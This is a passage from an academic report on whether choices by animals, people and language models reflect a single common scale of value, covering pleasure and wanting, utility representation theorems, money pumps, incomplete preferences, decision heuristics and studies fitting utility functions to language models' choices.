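The same doubt applies to Shizgal and Conover's rats, since the single dimension on which they compared tastes with brain stimulation could be how much they wanted each one. People with electrodes near the striatum, a region deep in the brain, pressed a button for stimulation almost continually. According to *Liking versus Wanting*, they showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly reported an urge to press again. If the rats' choices also reflected wanting, they could be evidence for a common currency without being evidence that the currency is pleasure.

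Wanting can even appear before an animal has enjoyed the thing it wants. *Wanting and liking* describes rats that had learned to retreat from a cue for unpleasantly salty food. Researchers then gave them injections that mimicked the brain's signals of a sodium shortage. The rats approached the cue, although they had never been short of salt and so had never learned that it could taste good. A memory of past pleasure can't explain this. Carruthers could reply that the brain evaluates the cue based on the body's current state, so the rat anticipates something good without having experienced it.

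Addiction is harder to explain in this way. Berridge and Robinson argue that addiction is essentially an excessive growth of wanting, and some addicts pursue a drug that they neither enjoy nor expect to enjoy. Cabanac answered that the drug relieves the misery of withdrawal, so taking it still increases the sum of pleasures. But *Liking versus Wanting* argues that an addict's distress can come from the frustration of a goal they already have, in which case relief from it can't explain how they acquired the goal. The draft concludes that people acquire goals in two ways. They can imagine the options and respond to them with pleasure or displeasure, or the brain's reward systems can activate a goal directly.

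If that is right, pleasure is at most one of the things that determine choices. But the two systems normally work together, and stimulating one with an electrode is unusual, so expected pleasure could still be a good guide to most everyday choices.

### Mountaineering and other unpleasant pursuits

A referee of Cabanac's paper objected that people go on diets, take unpleasant courses and make sacrifices for their friends. Cabanac replied that these are conflicts between motivations like the ones he had studied, in which a larger pleasure outweighs the displeasure. Mountaineering is a hard test of this reply, because climbers pay to be cold, exhausted and in danger.

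A hedonist can point to pleasures that an outsider might overlook. Walton College's *Why do consumers risk their lives to climb mountains* summarises a study, based on interviews and observation, in which climbers' satisfaction came mainly from things other than the summit, such as training, managing danger skilfully and belonging to a community. Ebert and Robertson write in *A Plea for Risk* that the danger is part of the attraction for many mountaineers.

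These findings show that climbing has rewards, but not that the rewards outweigh the misery or that climbers go because of them. If a hedonist assumes that anyone who climbs must get enough pleasure from it, no climb could disprove the theory. Cabanac's video game experiment shows how to avoid this problem. Researchers could ask climbers to rate the cold, the fear, the pride and the companionship separately, then use the ratings to predict when each climber will turn back.

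Carruthers has an easier answer, since on his view a climber need only represent reaching the summit as good. The publisher's description of *Human Motives* (2024) also stresses that people need not believe an option will bring them pleasure. But this makes his claim less distinctive, because saying that people choose what they represent as best is close to saying that they have an internal scale of value. Many people who doubt that pleasure drives every choice would accept that.

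### Do the two answers compete?

Cabanac proposed pleasure as a proximal currency, the internal quantity that an animal compares when it chooses. McNamara and Houston's fitness is an ultimate currency, so the two proposals don't compete.

The bird example shows how the two could be compatible. Suppose a unit of food gives the bird 5 units of pleasure when it is well fed and 10 when it is hungry, and each 1% risk of death gives it 1 unit of fear when well fed and 0.8 when hungry. Subtracting fear from pleasure gives exactly ten times the scores in the table, so the bird makes the choices that are best for its fitness without representing its future offspring. Alliesthesia takes the place of the marginal value of reserves by making food more pleasant when the bird needs it more.

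Artificial sweeteners rate higher on the scale of pleasure than on the scale of fitness. Cabanac argues that evolution made sweetness pleasant because sweet foods usually contain energy, and that chemists have since separated sweetness from energy. The pleasure that selection produced helps explain why someone drinks a diet cola today. If Carruthers is right that pleasure represents adaptive value, the pleasure of the cola is also partly mistaken, because it represents a benefit that the cola doesn't provide.

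The serious alternatives to pleasure as a common currency are other internal quantities, chiefly wanting. Cabanac's ratings support pleasure in people deciding whether a game is worth enduring the cold, while Berridge's experiments support wanting in animals that work for food they enjoy no more than before.

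## When do an agent's choices fit one utility scale?

People who debate whether animals compare options by pleasure or by wanting assume that there is a scale to identify. Economists and decision theorists have instead worked out which patterns of choice fit a utility scale, whatever is going on inside the chooser.

### Ranking a finite number of options

An agent's preferences over a finite number of options need to meet only two conditions to fit an ordinal scale. Let x ≿ y mean that the agent considers x at least as good as y.

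- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≿ y or y ≿ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.

The agent prefers x to y if x ≿ y holds but y ≿ x doesn't. It is indifferent between them if both hold.

We can then set each option's utility to the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Suppose a thirsty animal likes water best, is indifferent between food and shelter, and likes rest least. Water gets 4, food and shelter get 3 each, and rest gets 1.

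This works for any complete and transitive preferences. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as every option counted for y, so x's count can't be lower. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, x's count is higher, because it includes x itself and y's count doesn't.

An agent's choices cannot fit one utility scale if its preferences form a cycle. If an animal preferred water to food, food to shelter and shelter to water, water would need a higher utility than itself.

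### Strict priorities over continuous amounts

Completeness and transitivity are no longer enough to guarantee a utility scale when amounts of goods, such as food and water, can vary continuously. Suppose an animal always takes the bundle with more food, and considers water only when the amounts of food are equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no assignment of real numbers to the bundles represents them.

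To see why, suppose that there were such a utility function U.

1. For any amount of food x, the animal prefers x with a litre of water to x with none. U(x, 1) is therefore higher than U(x, 0), and at least one fraction lies between the two numbers. Pick one.
2. If x′ is even slightly larger than x, the animal prefers x′ with no water to x with a litre. The interval for x′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for x, so the two fractions differ.
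3. Every possible amount of food now has its own fraction. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than fractions, so this can't happen.

In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu showed that complete and transitive preferences over such bundles always have a utility function if they are also continuous. Continuity means that if a series of bundles gets ever closer to x, and each is at least as good as y, then x is at least as good as y too. The same must hold for "no better than". The animal with lexicographic preferences violates this condition. It prefers 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on kilograms of food without water to 1 kilogram with a litre of water. But these bundles approach 1 kilogram without water, which it likes less than 1 kilogram with a litre.

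A real animal can distinguish only so many amounts, so its choices can fit an ordinal utility scale even if it would never give up any food for water. If it recognises 100 levels of food and 100 of water, each numbered from 0 to 99, then 100 × food + water represents its lexicographic preferences exactly, because one more level of food adds 100 and water can add at most 99.

### Measuring utility with lotteries

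Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained a cardinal scale by considering preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. They required completeness and transitivity for lotteries, plus two further axioms:

- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
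- Independence: the agent prefers A to B if and only if it prefers a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, for any C and any p above zero.

*There are no coherence theorems* explains that, according to the theorem, we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The utilities are unique except for their unit and zero point.

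Suppose a thirsty animal prefers water to food and food to shelter. We can set the utility of water at 1 and of shelter at 0, because the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. We then offer the animal a choice between food for certain and a gamble that gives it either water or shelter. Suppose it takes the food when the chance of water is 50% and gambles when the chance is 90%. If it is indifferent at 70%, the utility of food is 0.7.

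We can use this number to predict other choices. Suppose the animal can choose between an even chance of food or shelter and a 40% chance of water, with shelter otherwise. Food is as good as a 70% chance of water, so by independence we can replace food with that gamble. The first option then becomes a 35% chance of water, so the animal should choose the 40% chance.

The 0.7 combines how much the animal likes food with how it feels about risk. A cautious animal might give up guaranteed food only for a high chance of water, even if it likes food only a little more than shelter. The theorem therefore doesn't show that food is 70% of the way from shelter to water in pleasure, or in any other internal quantity.

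People also break the independence axiom. In Maurice Allais's 1953 example, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore this shared part, so no expected utility function fits both preferences.

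### Money pumps

The best-known argument for transitivity is that a trader could exploit anyone whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose an animal prefers water to food, shelter to water, and food to shelter, each strongly enough to give up a berry for the swap. If it starts with food, it gives the trader one berry to swap food for water, another to swap water for shelter, and a third to swap shelter for food, which leaves it with the food it started with and three fewer berries.

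Johan Gustafsson sets a stricter test in *Money-Pump Arguments*. An otherwise rational victim must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what choices it would face. The simple pump fails this test if the trader leaves after a refusal. An animal that looks ahead realises that if it holds shelter, it will pay to get its food back. Swapping water for shelter would therefore leave it with food and three fewer berries, which is worse than keeping the water. So it swaps food for water and stops, having paid one berry for something it prefers.

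In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a trader who makes three visits, returning even if refused. On the last visit, the animal will move one step around the circle from whatever it holds. On each earlier visit, accepting would make it finish one step further round than refusing would, and it always prefers the next step. It therefore accepts all three times and loses three berries, even though it foresaw the loss. It could avoid this by deciding in advance to refuse and keeping to that plan, but on each visit it would have to act against its current preference.

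This is a strong argument against strict cycles, but transitivity also rules out some preferences that contain no strict cycle. An animal might prefer water to food but be indifferent between food and shelter and between shelter and water. A trader could get it to swap water for shelter and shelter for food, then charge it to get the water back. But the animal could have declined either of the first two swaps without violating its preferences, so it isn't bound to lose.

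### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is more controversial than transitivity. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may not prefer either one. This could be indifference, but the small-improvement argument suggests that it often isn't. If the person were indifferent, adding $1,000 a year to the law salary should make them prefer law. If they still prefer neither, their preferences are incomplete.

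The person may instead have a preference that they haven't worked out yet, or it may be indeterminate which career they prefer, much as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions a common defence of completeness, that people make choices in the end. This defence works if preferences are patterns of choice. But if they are states inside the agent, a person can pick law without preferring it to the other career. Repeated choices could still provide evidence of a gap in the person's preferences, if small improvements to either career didn't change what they picked. Their choices may also depend on how someone presents the options. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) argues that such changes are systematic rather than random fluctuations around a complete ranking.

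In 1962 Robert Aumann showed how much of expected utility theory still holds without completeness. Under his axioms, a utility function still ranks one option above another whenever the agent prefers it. But the function also ranks options between which the agent has no preference, so the agent's preferences can't be recovered from the function alone. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok avoided this loss of information by using a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one lottery to another only if none of the functions ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher.

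The career example needs two functions, which we can think of as security and creativity:

| Career | Security | Creativity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Law with a higher salary | 8.2 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| Music | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Teaching | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |

Both functions rank the better-paid law job above the ordinary one, so the person prefers it. Only one of them ranks the better-paid job above music, so there is a gap between those two. The sum of the two functions is a single function of Aumann's kind. It correctly ranks the better-paid job above the ordinary one, but it also ranks it above music, which doesn't match the person's preferences.

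When preferences are represented by a set of utility functions, the person can prefer a gamble to teaching without preferring either of its outcomes to teaching. A coin toss between law and music has an expected utility of 6 for security and 5 for creativity. Both are higher than for teaching, so the person must prefer the coin toss, even though they prefer neither law nor music to teaching. Harvey Lederman, in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), considers a principle that forbids this: anyone who prefers one lottery to another should prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that if preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of options, this principle conflicts with independence. A defender of gaps therefore has to accept preferences like the one for the coin toss, or give up independence and find another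 way to evaluate lotteries.

### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

A trader could try to exploit the person by offering music in exchange for the better-paid law job, and then the ordinary law job in exchange for music. The person has no preference in either exchange, so they may accept both and end up with the ordinary law job, which is worse than the one they started with.

*There are no coherence theorems* gives the agent a way to avoid this, which is never to choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the better-paid law job for music, the agent would refuse the ordinary law job. This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, because it only restricts choices that those preferences leave open. The essay also argues that none of the theorems people cite as proof shows that agents who don't maximize expected utility are liable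 to end up worse off by their own standards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, isn't about exploitation.

Gustafsson would reject the rule, because he holds that rational choice depends only on what can still happen. If two people each have a music career and can swap it for the ordinary law job, the same choices should be rational for both, whatever jobs they turned down earlier. So if swapping is permissible for someone who never had a law job, it is also permissible for someone who gave up the better-paid one. A person with gaps can therefore rationally end up with the worse law job, and Gustafsson takes that to be a defect in their preferences.

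Another reply is that the rule gradually fills in the gaps in an agent's preferences. Someone who has swapped the better-paid law job for music will now always choose music over the ordinary law job, as if they preferred it. An observer who saw only their later choices might conclude that their preferences were complete. But the rule doesn't settle every choice, since it still allows them to swap music for the better-paid law job.

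I think the rule protects agents with a memory from exploitation. The case for completeness then depends on whether past options should matter to a rational choice, and I find it hard to see why they shouldn't when remembering them prevents a loss.

### Why a utility function isn't a mechanism

A representation theorem proves that numbers matching an agent's preferences exist, but not that the agent has or uses them. An animal with ten behaviours might have 45 separate rules, one for each pair. If the rules happen to contain no cycles, its choices fit an ordinal scale, so it has an ultimate currency but no proximal one.

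An animal can also have a proximal currency even though its choices fit no utility function exactly. It may compare everything on one internal scale, but with some random error each time. If water, food and shelter are close in value, it will sometimes choose water over food, food over shelter and shelter over water.

A theorist who can redescribe the options can also easily fit a utility function to choices already made. Someone who takes the smaller of two slices of cake but the larger of two apples can have consistent preferences if "a larger slice, when it would look greedy" counts as a separate option. A fitted utility function is more informative if it predicts choices that the theorist didn't use to fit it, including choices in a different setting.

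### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on 23 large language models. They gave each model pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and the model had to choose between them by answering "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders.

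They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing x over y depends on the difference between their averages, relative to the size of the variation:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

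Larger models had more consistent preferences, and in the largest, less than 1% of sampled triples were cycles. Larger models' utilities also fitted their choices between lotteries better. Some of the implied trade-offs were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would exchange about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. This goes beyond what a representation theorem can establish. But it doesn't show that the models use this information when they choose, as they would have to if the utilities were a proximal currency.

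The forced choice may have produced some of these preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o compared lives in different countries on a scale with a neutral option, it answered "No preference" every time. When that option was removed, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. Mazeika and colleagues allow for indifference by averaging over the two orders in which outcomes can be presented, so a model that always answers "A" is given a 50–50 preference. But this treats every such case as a tie, so it can't distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences.

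Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities changed little when they translated the questions, reworded them or surrounded them with unrelated software logs. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed the task, asking five models to make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. Exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. These rates are ratios of utilities, so they depend on where zero is set (here, at "no change") and can vary widely when utilities are near zero. But claims about how many lives a model would trade for another hold only if these ratios are stable.

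Other tests in 2026 looked for inconsistencies that a good overall fit can hide. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one, which would be a reversal. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But when the versions were compared with an outside alternative, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no reversal. This test is strict because one small dip counts as a failure, and most sequences did rise overall. Letting GPT-5.4 Nano reason before answering raised its score on this test from 25.3% to 58.2%, above the 41.3% of the larger GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

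Random error around one ranking doesn't seem to explain all the inconsistencies in language models' choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found more inconsistencies than any single scale with independent random errors would produce. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, although one ranking was enough for some models on some tasks. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models on choices between moral violations and found that 36 of 60 sets of choices each fitted a single order. Averaging each model's choices across sets gave four of the five models a consistent ranking, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. They recorded answers without letting the models reason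 first, which may have made the models look less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports greater consistency, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1 on economic choices.

Even a utility function that predicts choices well may not predict other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know what had been promised preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better. When they were urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work in 76.8%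 of comparisons. The models also responded to some consequences, writing worse when success would fund something harmful.

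## Can an agent choose well without one scale?

A utility function can fit an agent's choices without playing any part in producing them. Animals, robots and people can make sensible choices in other ways, some of which don't involve assigning any option an overall value.

### Overrides and layers

One of the simplest mechanisms for choosing without a single scale is the hormone that stops the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* from eating its own eggs. Stuart (1978) studied an egg-laying hormone in *Aplysia*, a related animal that grazes on algae. Seven starved animals stopped eating about 17 minutes after an injection of an extract containing the hormone, and their first eggs appeared about 12 minutes after that. Since they stopped before laying, they can't have been reacting to the eggs, and they stopped even though they had been starved.

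An override like this works well when one activity should nearly always give way to another. A slug that eats its eggs loses offspring, but it can usually make up for a missed meal. Weighing the two each time would rarely change the result.

Rodney Brooks built robots on a similar principle, using layers of simple controllers that each connect sensors to motors. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, another might make it wander, and a third might send it towards distant places. Some layers can suppress or replace the signals of others, and Spurrett treats the slug's hormone as an example of this. Nothing in the robot assigns values to avoiding, wandering and exploring, because the builder has decided in advance which layer takes priority in which conditions.

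Layers become awkward when the right choice depends on amounts. A layer could make a small bird feed in the open only when its energy reserves are low, but the best cut-off also depends on how much food is available and how dangerous it is to fetch. The builder then needs either a separate rule for each combination of these quantities or a single rule that combines them, and that single rule is close to a common scale.

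*Pleurobranchaea* itself combines quantities in other decisions. *Neuromodulatory Control of a Goal-Directed Decision* (Hirayama, Moroz and colleagues, 2014) reports that the effects of sensation, satiety and learning add up in the nerve network that controls the slug's feeding. When the network is excited enough, the slug turns towards things it would otherwise avoid. Of 20 slugs that were not very ready to feed, 18 turned away from taurine, a mildly noxious chemical, and 2 turned towards it. Twelve minutes after an injection of serotonin, which excites the network, only 3 turned away, while 6 turned towards the taurine and 11 did not turn. This mechanism needs only a threshold and one quantity that sums different kinds of influence, and it doesn't compare two options.

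### Is salience a currency?

An animal with many behaviours needs some way to settle conflicts between them. *Neural Control of Action Selection Among Innate Behaviors* (Jiang and Pan, 2022) compares several possible circuits. In one, a race, support for each behaviour builds up separately until one reaches a threshold, but two behaviours might reach it together. In mutual inhibition, each behaviour suppresses all the others, which prevents such ties but takes n(n − 1) connections for n behaviours, or 90 for ten. A central selector connected to each behaviour in both directions needs only 2n, or 20.

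The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, may be such a selector. The model in *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) inhibits every action by default. It selects an action by lifting its inhibition of that action while maintaining or increasing its inhibition of the rest.

The researchers used the model to control a small robot that imitated a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. The robot collected foil-covered cylinders, which stood for food, and dropped them in lit corners, which stood for safe places. Each of its five behaviours had a salience, a weighted sum of signals from the sensors and from simulated hunger and fear. A behaviour already under way got a bonus. The selector's only information about the behaviours was their saliences.

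Suppose, with invented numbers, that looking for a cylinder has a salience of 0.6 and that the salience of following the wall equals the robot's fear. Without a bonus, a robot following the wall leaves it when its fear drops below 0.6. With a bonus of 0.2, it stays until its fear drops below 0.4. The bonus keeps the robot from switching back and forth when the two behaviours are closely matched.

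Prescott and colleagues call salience a "common currency". It meets half of Spurrett's definition of a proximal currency, since the process that selects actions uses it. The other half is that it carries information about the values of actions, and whether it does depends on the weights. The researchers tuned the robot's weights by hand, while in animals genes and learning would have to do this. A badly tuned robot would still select actions by salience, but its saliences would be a poor guide to what was good for it. Salience is therefore a common scale of how strongly each action competes for control of the body, much like McFarland and Sibly's tendencies. It is also a scale of value only if something keeps it matched to the actions' benefits.

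The sizes of the saliences matter as well as their order. When the researchers lowered simulated dopamine, the robot slowed down and eventually couldn't start moving, and raising the saliences partly restored its movement. When they raised dopamine too far, actions that had lost the competition distorted the robot's movements.

Prescott and colleagues allow that brains may also select actions in ways that don't involve salience. Male fruit flies may be an example. Jiang and Pan describe a cluster of neurons that makes males more ready both to court and to fight. When these neurons are active, a male courts a moving object but attacks another male. What he meets helps determine whether he courts or fights, so he may not need to compare the values of the two.

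### Shortcuts for complicated choices

People often face options that differ in several ways, like these three apartments (the numbers are invented):

| Apartment | Minutes to the centre | Monthly rent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | $1,000 | 50 m² |
| B | 15 | $800 | 40 m² |
| C | 30 | $900 | 60 m² |

Someone with a common scale could convert everything to dollars. If they would pay $10 a month to save a minute of travel and the same for an extra square metre, they would add $10 to the rent for each minute and subtract $10 for each square metre. That gives adjusted rents of $600 for A, $550 for B and $600 for C, so they should take B, the lowest.

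Psychologists have found that people often use heuristics, or shortcuts, instead. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, describes two of them. In one, the priority heuristic, people compare options on the most important attribute first. If the difference is large enough, they choose the better option. If not, they move to the next attribute. Suppose the person ranks location first, rent second and size third, and ignores differences smaller than 10 minutes, $150 and 10 m². A and B differ by only 5 minutes on location, so the person compares rent and prefers B, which is $200 cheaper. B also beats C on location because it is 15 minutes closer, so the person chooses B without looking at the sizes.

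In elimination by aspects, an agent starts with the most important requirement, discards every option that fails it, and moves to the next requirement until one option is left. A limit of 20 minutes removes C, and a limit of $850 then removes A, which leaves B. Someone who started by requiring at least 50 m² would remove B, and a limit of $950 would then remove A, which leaves C.

Both heuristics are noncompensatory, meaning an advantage on one attribute can't make up for a failure on another. This sometimes leads to bad choices. If B had only 20 m², the dollar scale would put it at $750, the worst of the three, but the priority heuristic would still select it.

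The priority heuristic can also produce a cycle. Suppose the person ignored location differences of less than 18 minutes. B would still beat A on rent. B and C would now be too close on location and rent to decide between them, so C would win on size. But A is 20 minutes closer than C, so A would beat C.

Still, Sripada cites several studies in which simple heuristics identified the best option nearly as often as far more complex methods, and sometimes more often. The heuristics do well when a few attributes account for most of the difference between options. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv conclude that people can compare very different goods without computing their values.

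### Does value select the heuristic?

Sripada replies that people must first select a heuristic, and that they use value to select it. He relies on a model by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which people learn how well each strategy works for each kind of problem. A strategy's value is the benefit of the choices it leads to, minus the time and effort it takes.

Suppose a full comparison finds the best apartment 95% of the time and takes $20 worth of effort, while a heuristic finds it 85% of the time and takes $2 worth. If finding the best apartment is worth $100, the full comparison is worth $95 − $20 = $75 on average, and the heuristic is worth $85 − $2 = $83. If finding it is worth $1,000, the values are $930 and $848. The person should therefore use the heuristic in the first case and the full comparison in the second.

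Lieder and Griffiths tested their model against three simpler accounts of how people select strategies, and Sripada reports that the results favoured it. Kool, Gershman and Cushman similarly found that people relied more on planning when accurate choices brought larger rewards, but only in tasks where planning improved accuracy. A rule of thinking harder whenever the stakes are high would not predict that difference.

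Even on this reply, someone following a heuristic doesn't choose between the apartments by their overall value. The scale ranks strategies, and a person could have such a scale without having one for apartments.

The reply also assumes that people can tell how well their past choices turned out. In Lieder and Griffiths's model, a strategy is accurate if it finds the option with the highest value. If a short commute, a low rent and a large living room had no common scale even after people had lived with them for years, nobody could learn which heuristic was more accurate. Sripada's argument therefore works only if outcomes share a scale, which some of his opponents deny.

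### Choosing by rank

According to a theory called decision by sampling, people judge a quantity by its rank among the examples that come to mind. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, illustrate it with income. Someone who thinks of two lower incomes and six higher ones gives their own a rank of 2 out of 8, or 0.25. If they had thought of four lower and four higher, the rank would have been 0.5. The person only has to compare two incomes at a time and judge which is larger.

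Ranks can also guide trade-offs. A mug in the 80th percentile for quality and the 20th for price looks like a good deal.

Sripada doesn't count ranks as a common currency, because by his definition a currency must show how large values are, or how much they differ. But the mug example puts quality and price on one scale, from 0 to 100. Unusually, the exchange rate between them depends on the sample. In a shop full of expensive mugs, the same $15 mug might fall from the 20th percentile for price to the 5th, and so look like an even better deal.

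### Covering values

Walasek and Brown reject the idea of a universal scale. They argue that people can compare options only with respect to a "covering value", which serves as a common currency in one context.

They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. The first has an h-index (a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. The first is better at research and the second at teaching. If no higher value combines research and teaching, there is no fact about whether a lead of 22 on the h-index outweighs a deficit of 3 in teaching. Trade-offs are still possible within a single covering value. For example, a candidate's extraversion might make up for a lack of conscientiousness if both traits contribute to good teaching.

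When only one covering value is relevant, the choice is easy. When both are relevant, the university can let one of them decide or count how many each candidate wins. Either way, it uses only who is better on each value, because it cannot compare the size of a lead in research with the size of a lead in teaching. This is how Walasek and Brown derive choice by rank from incommensurable values. They leave out gambles, where the size of a difference can matter even within a single covering value.

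In one study, the amount people paid to relieve pain depended strongly on how much money they had available. In other experiments, people choosing between apartments that varied in rent and distance could answer that they "cannot compare" them, and did so almost 20% of the time. They mostly gave this answer where they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. These results count against a fixed exchange rate that people can simply look up, but people with a common scale might also give such answers if they were unsure where the options fell on it.

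The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects that some choices between very different goods are easy. He imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, which suggests that she can trade one risk against the other. Walasek and Brown answer that a noncompensatory rule, such as ignoring any risk below 1 in 1,000, could lead to the same choice.

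An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by raising the risk of miscarriage in a series of imagined cases. Under a fixed rule, people would start to refuse the treatment at the same level of risk whether the infection was mild or deadly. If they accepted more risk for a deadlier infection, they would be trading the risk of miscarriage against the danger of the infection.

Walasek and Brown also have to explain what makes a covering value relevant. They point out that people are sometimes more hungry than thirsty and sometimes the reverse, which explains why they want fries at one time and sorbet at another. But being more hungry than thirsty already involves comparing hunger with thirst. An animal could avoid this comparison by continuing to serve the same need as before, as Richman and colleagues' mice often did, but the relative strength of the two needs also affected those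 mice's choices.

### Arrow's theorem and the three apartments

Counting wins doesn't always produce a winner. In the table of apartments, A beats B on location and size, B beats C on location and rent, and C beats A on rent and size, so the preferences form a cycle. The table has the same pattern of ranks as one of Walasek and Brown's examples.

Voting theorists know this as the Condorcet paradox, with voters in place of attributes. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't specific to counting wins. Applied to a single person, his theorem concerns any method that combines the rankings given by two or more attributes into one complete and transitive ranking of three or more options. No such method can meet all four of these conditions:

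- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one option is better than another on every attribute, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how the attributes rank those two.
- No single attribute always determines the overall order.

A person who always puts location first, and considers rent only to break ties, violates the last condition. Their choices are consistent, but they ignore almost entirely every attribute except location.

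Adding up ranks violates the third condition, because removing an option that the person wasn't going to take can reverse their choice. Walasek and Brown give an example in which three apartments, ranked on seven attributes, have totals of 13, 14 and 15. Lower totals are better, so the first apartment wins. If the second becomes unavailable, the totals for the first and third become 11 and 10, and the third apartment wins.

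The theorem doesn't apply to the dollar scale because the scale uses the sizes of differences as well as ranks. But the scale requires exchange rates between minutes, dollars and square metres, which don't exist if the values are incommensurable.

Walasek and Brown overstate the case when they describe cycles and reversals as an inevitable result of incommensurability, since strict priorities avoid both. Arrow's theorem shows that any other method must fail for some combinations of rankings, but these might be rare in practice. For example, counting wins never produces a cycle if the options can be arranged in a line so that each attribute's ranking falls steadily on either side of its top option.

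### The similarity effect

Real choices depend on which other options are available. Suppose people choose equally often between job candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who has the better work ethic. Then a third candidate, S, applies and is almost the same as A. B still gets about half of the choices, while A and S split the rest. This is called the similarity effect. If each candidate had a fixed value and people made independent random errors, S would take choices equally from A and B, leaving each candidate with about a third.

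Walasek and Brown argue that a common currency would require a fixed trade-off between personality and work ethic, which makes it hard to explain why people's choices change with context. They think the context changes which covering value people use, meaning the standard by which they compare the options.

But the similarity effect could also arise if everyone had a fixed scale. If half of the people always cared more about personality and half always cared more about work ethic, B would keep half of the choices. Researchers can rule this out by having the same people choose many times. They can also look for effects that no mixture of fixed rankings could produce. One is the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than A, but not clearly worse than B, leads people to choose A more often. If everyone's ranking were fixed, adding an option could never increase how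 often people choose A.

Sripada accepts that context effects are incompatible with standard expected utility theory, which requires consistent choices. He defends something different, an internal scale on which a person places the options while deciding. Where an option ends up can depend on what the person happens to notice. His main example is multi-attribute decision field theory, which works roughly as follows:

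1. The person's attention settles on one attribute, partly at random.
2. They compare the candidates on that attribute. Each one gains or loses the difference between its score and the average score of the others.
3. They add the result, with some random noise, to a running total for each candidate.
4. Their attention moves on, and they repeat the process until one total reaches a threshold.

Suppose A and S both score 8 for personality and 2 for work ethic, while B scores 2 and 8. Each moment of attention to personality adds 3 to the totals of A and S and takes 6 from B. Each moment on work ethic takes 3 from A and S and adds 6 to B. For simplicity, suppose the person stops after three moments and picks the highest total. If two moments went to personality, A and S have 3 each and B has −6, so random noise breaks the tie between A and S. If two went to work ethic, B wins with 6 against −3.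 If each attribute gets more attention equally often, the person chooses B half the time and A and S a quarter of the time each, which is the similarity effect.

This shows that an internal scale can produce context effects, but the scale is weaker than the word "currency" suggests. After two moments of attention to personality and one to work ethic, A has a total of 3 if S is a candidate and 6 if not. The total therefore doesn't measure A's worth independently of the alternatives. In this report's terms, Sripada keeps a proximal currency in these cases but gives up an ultimate one.

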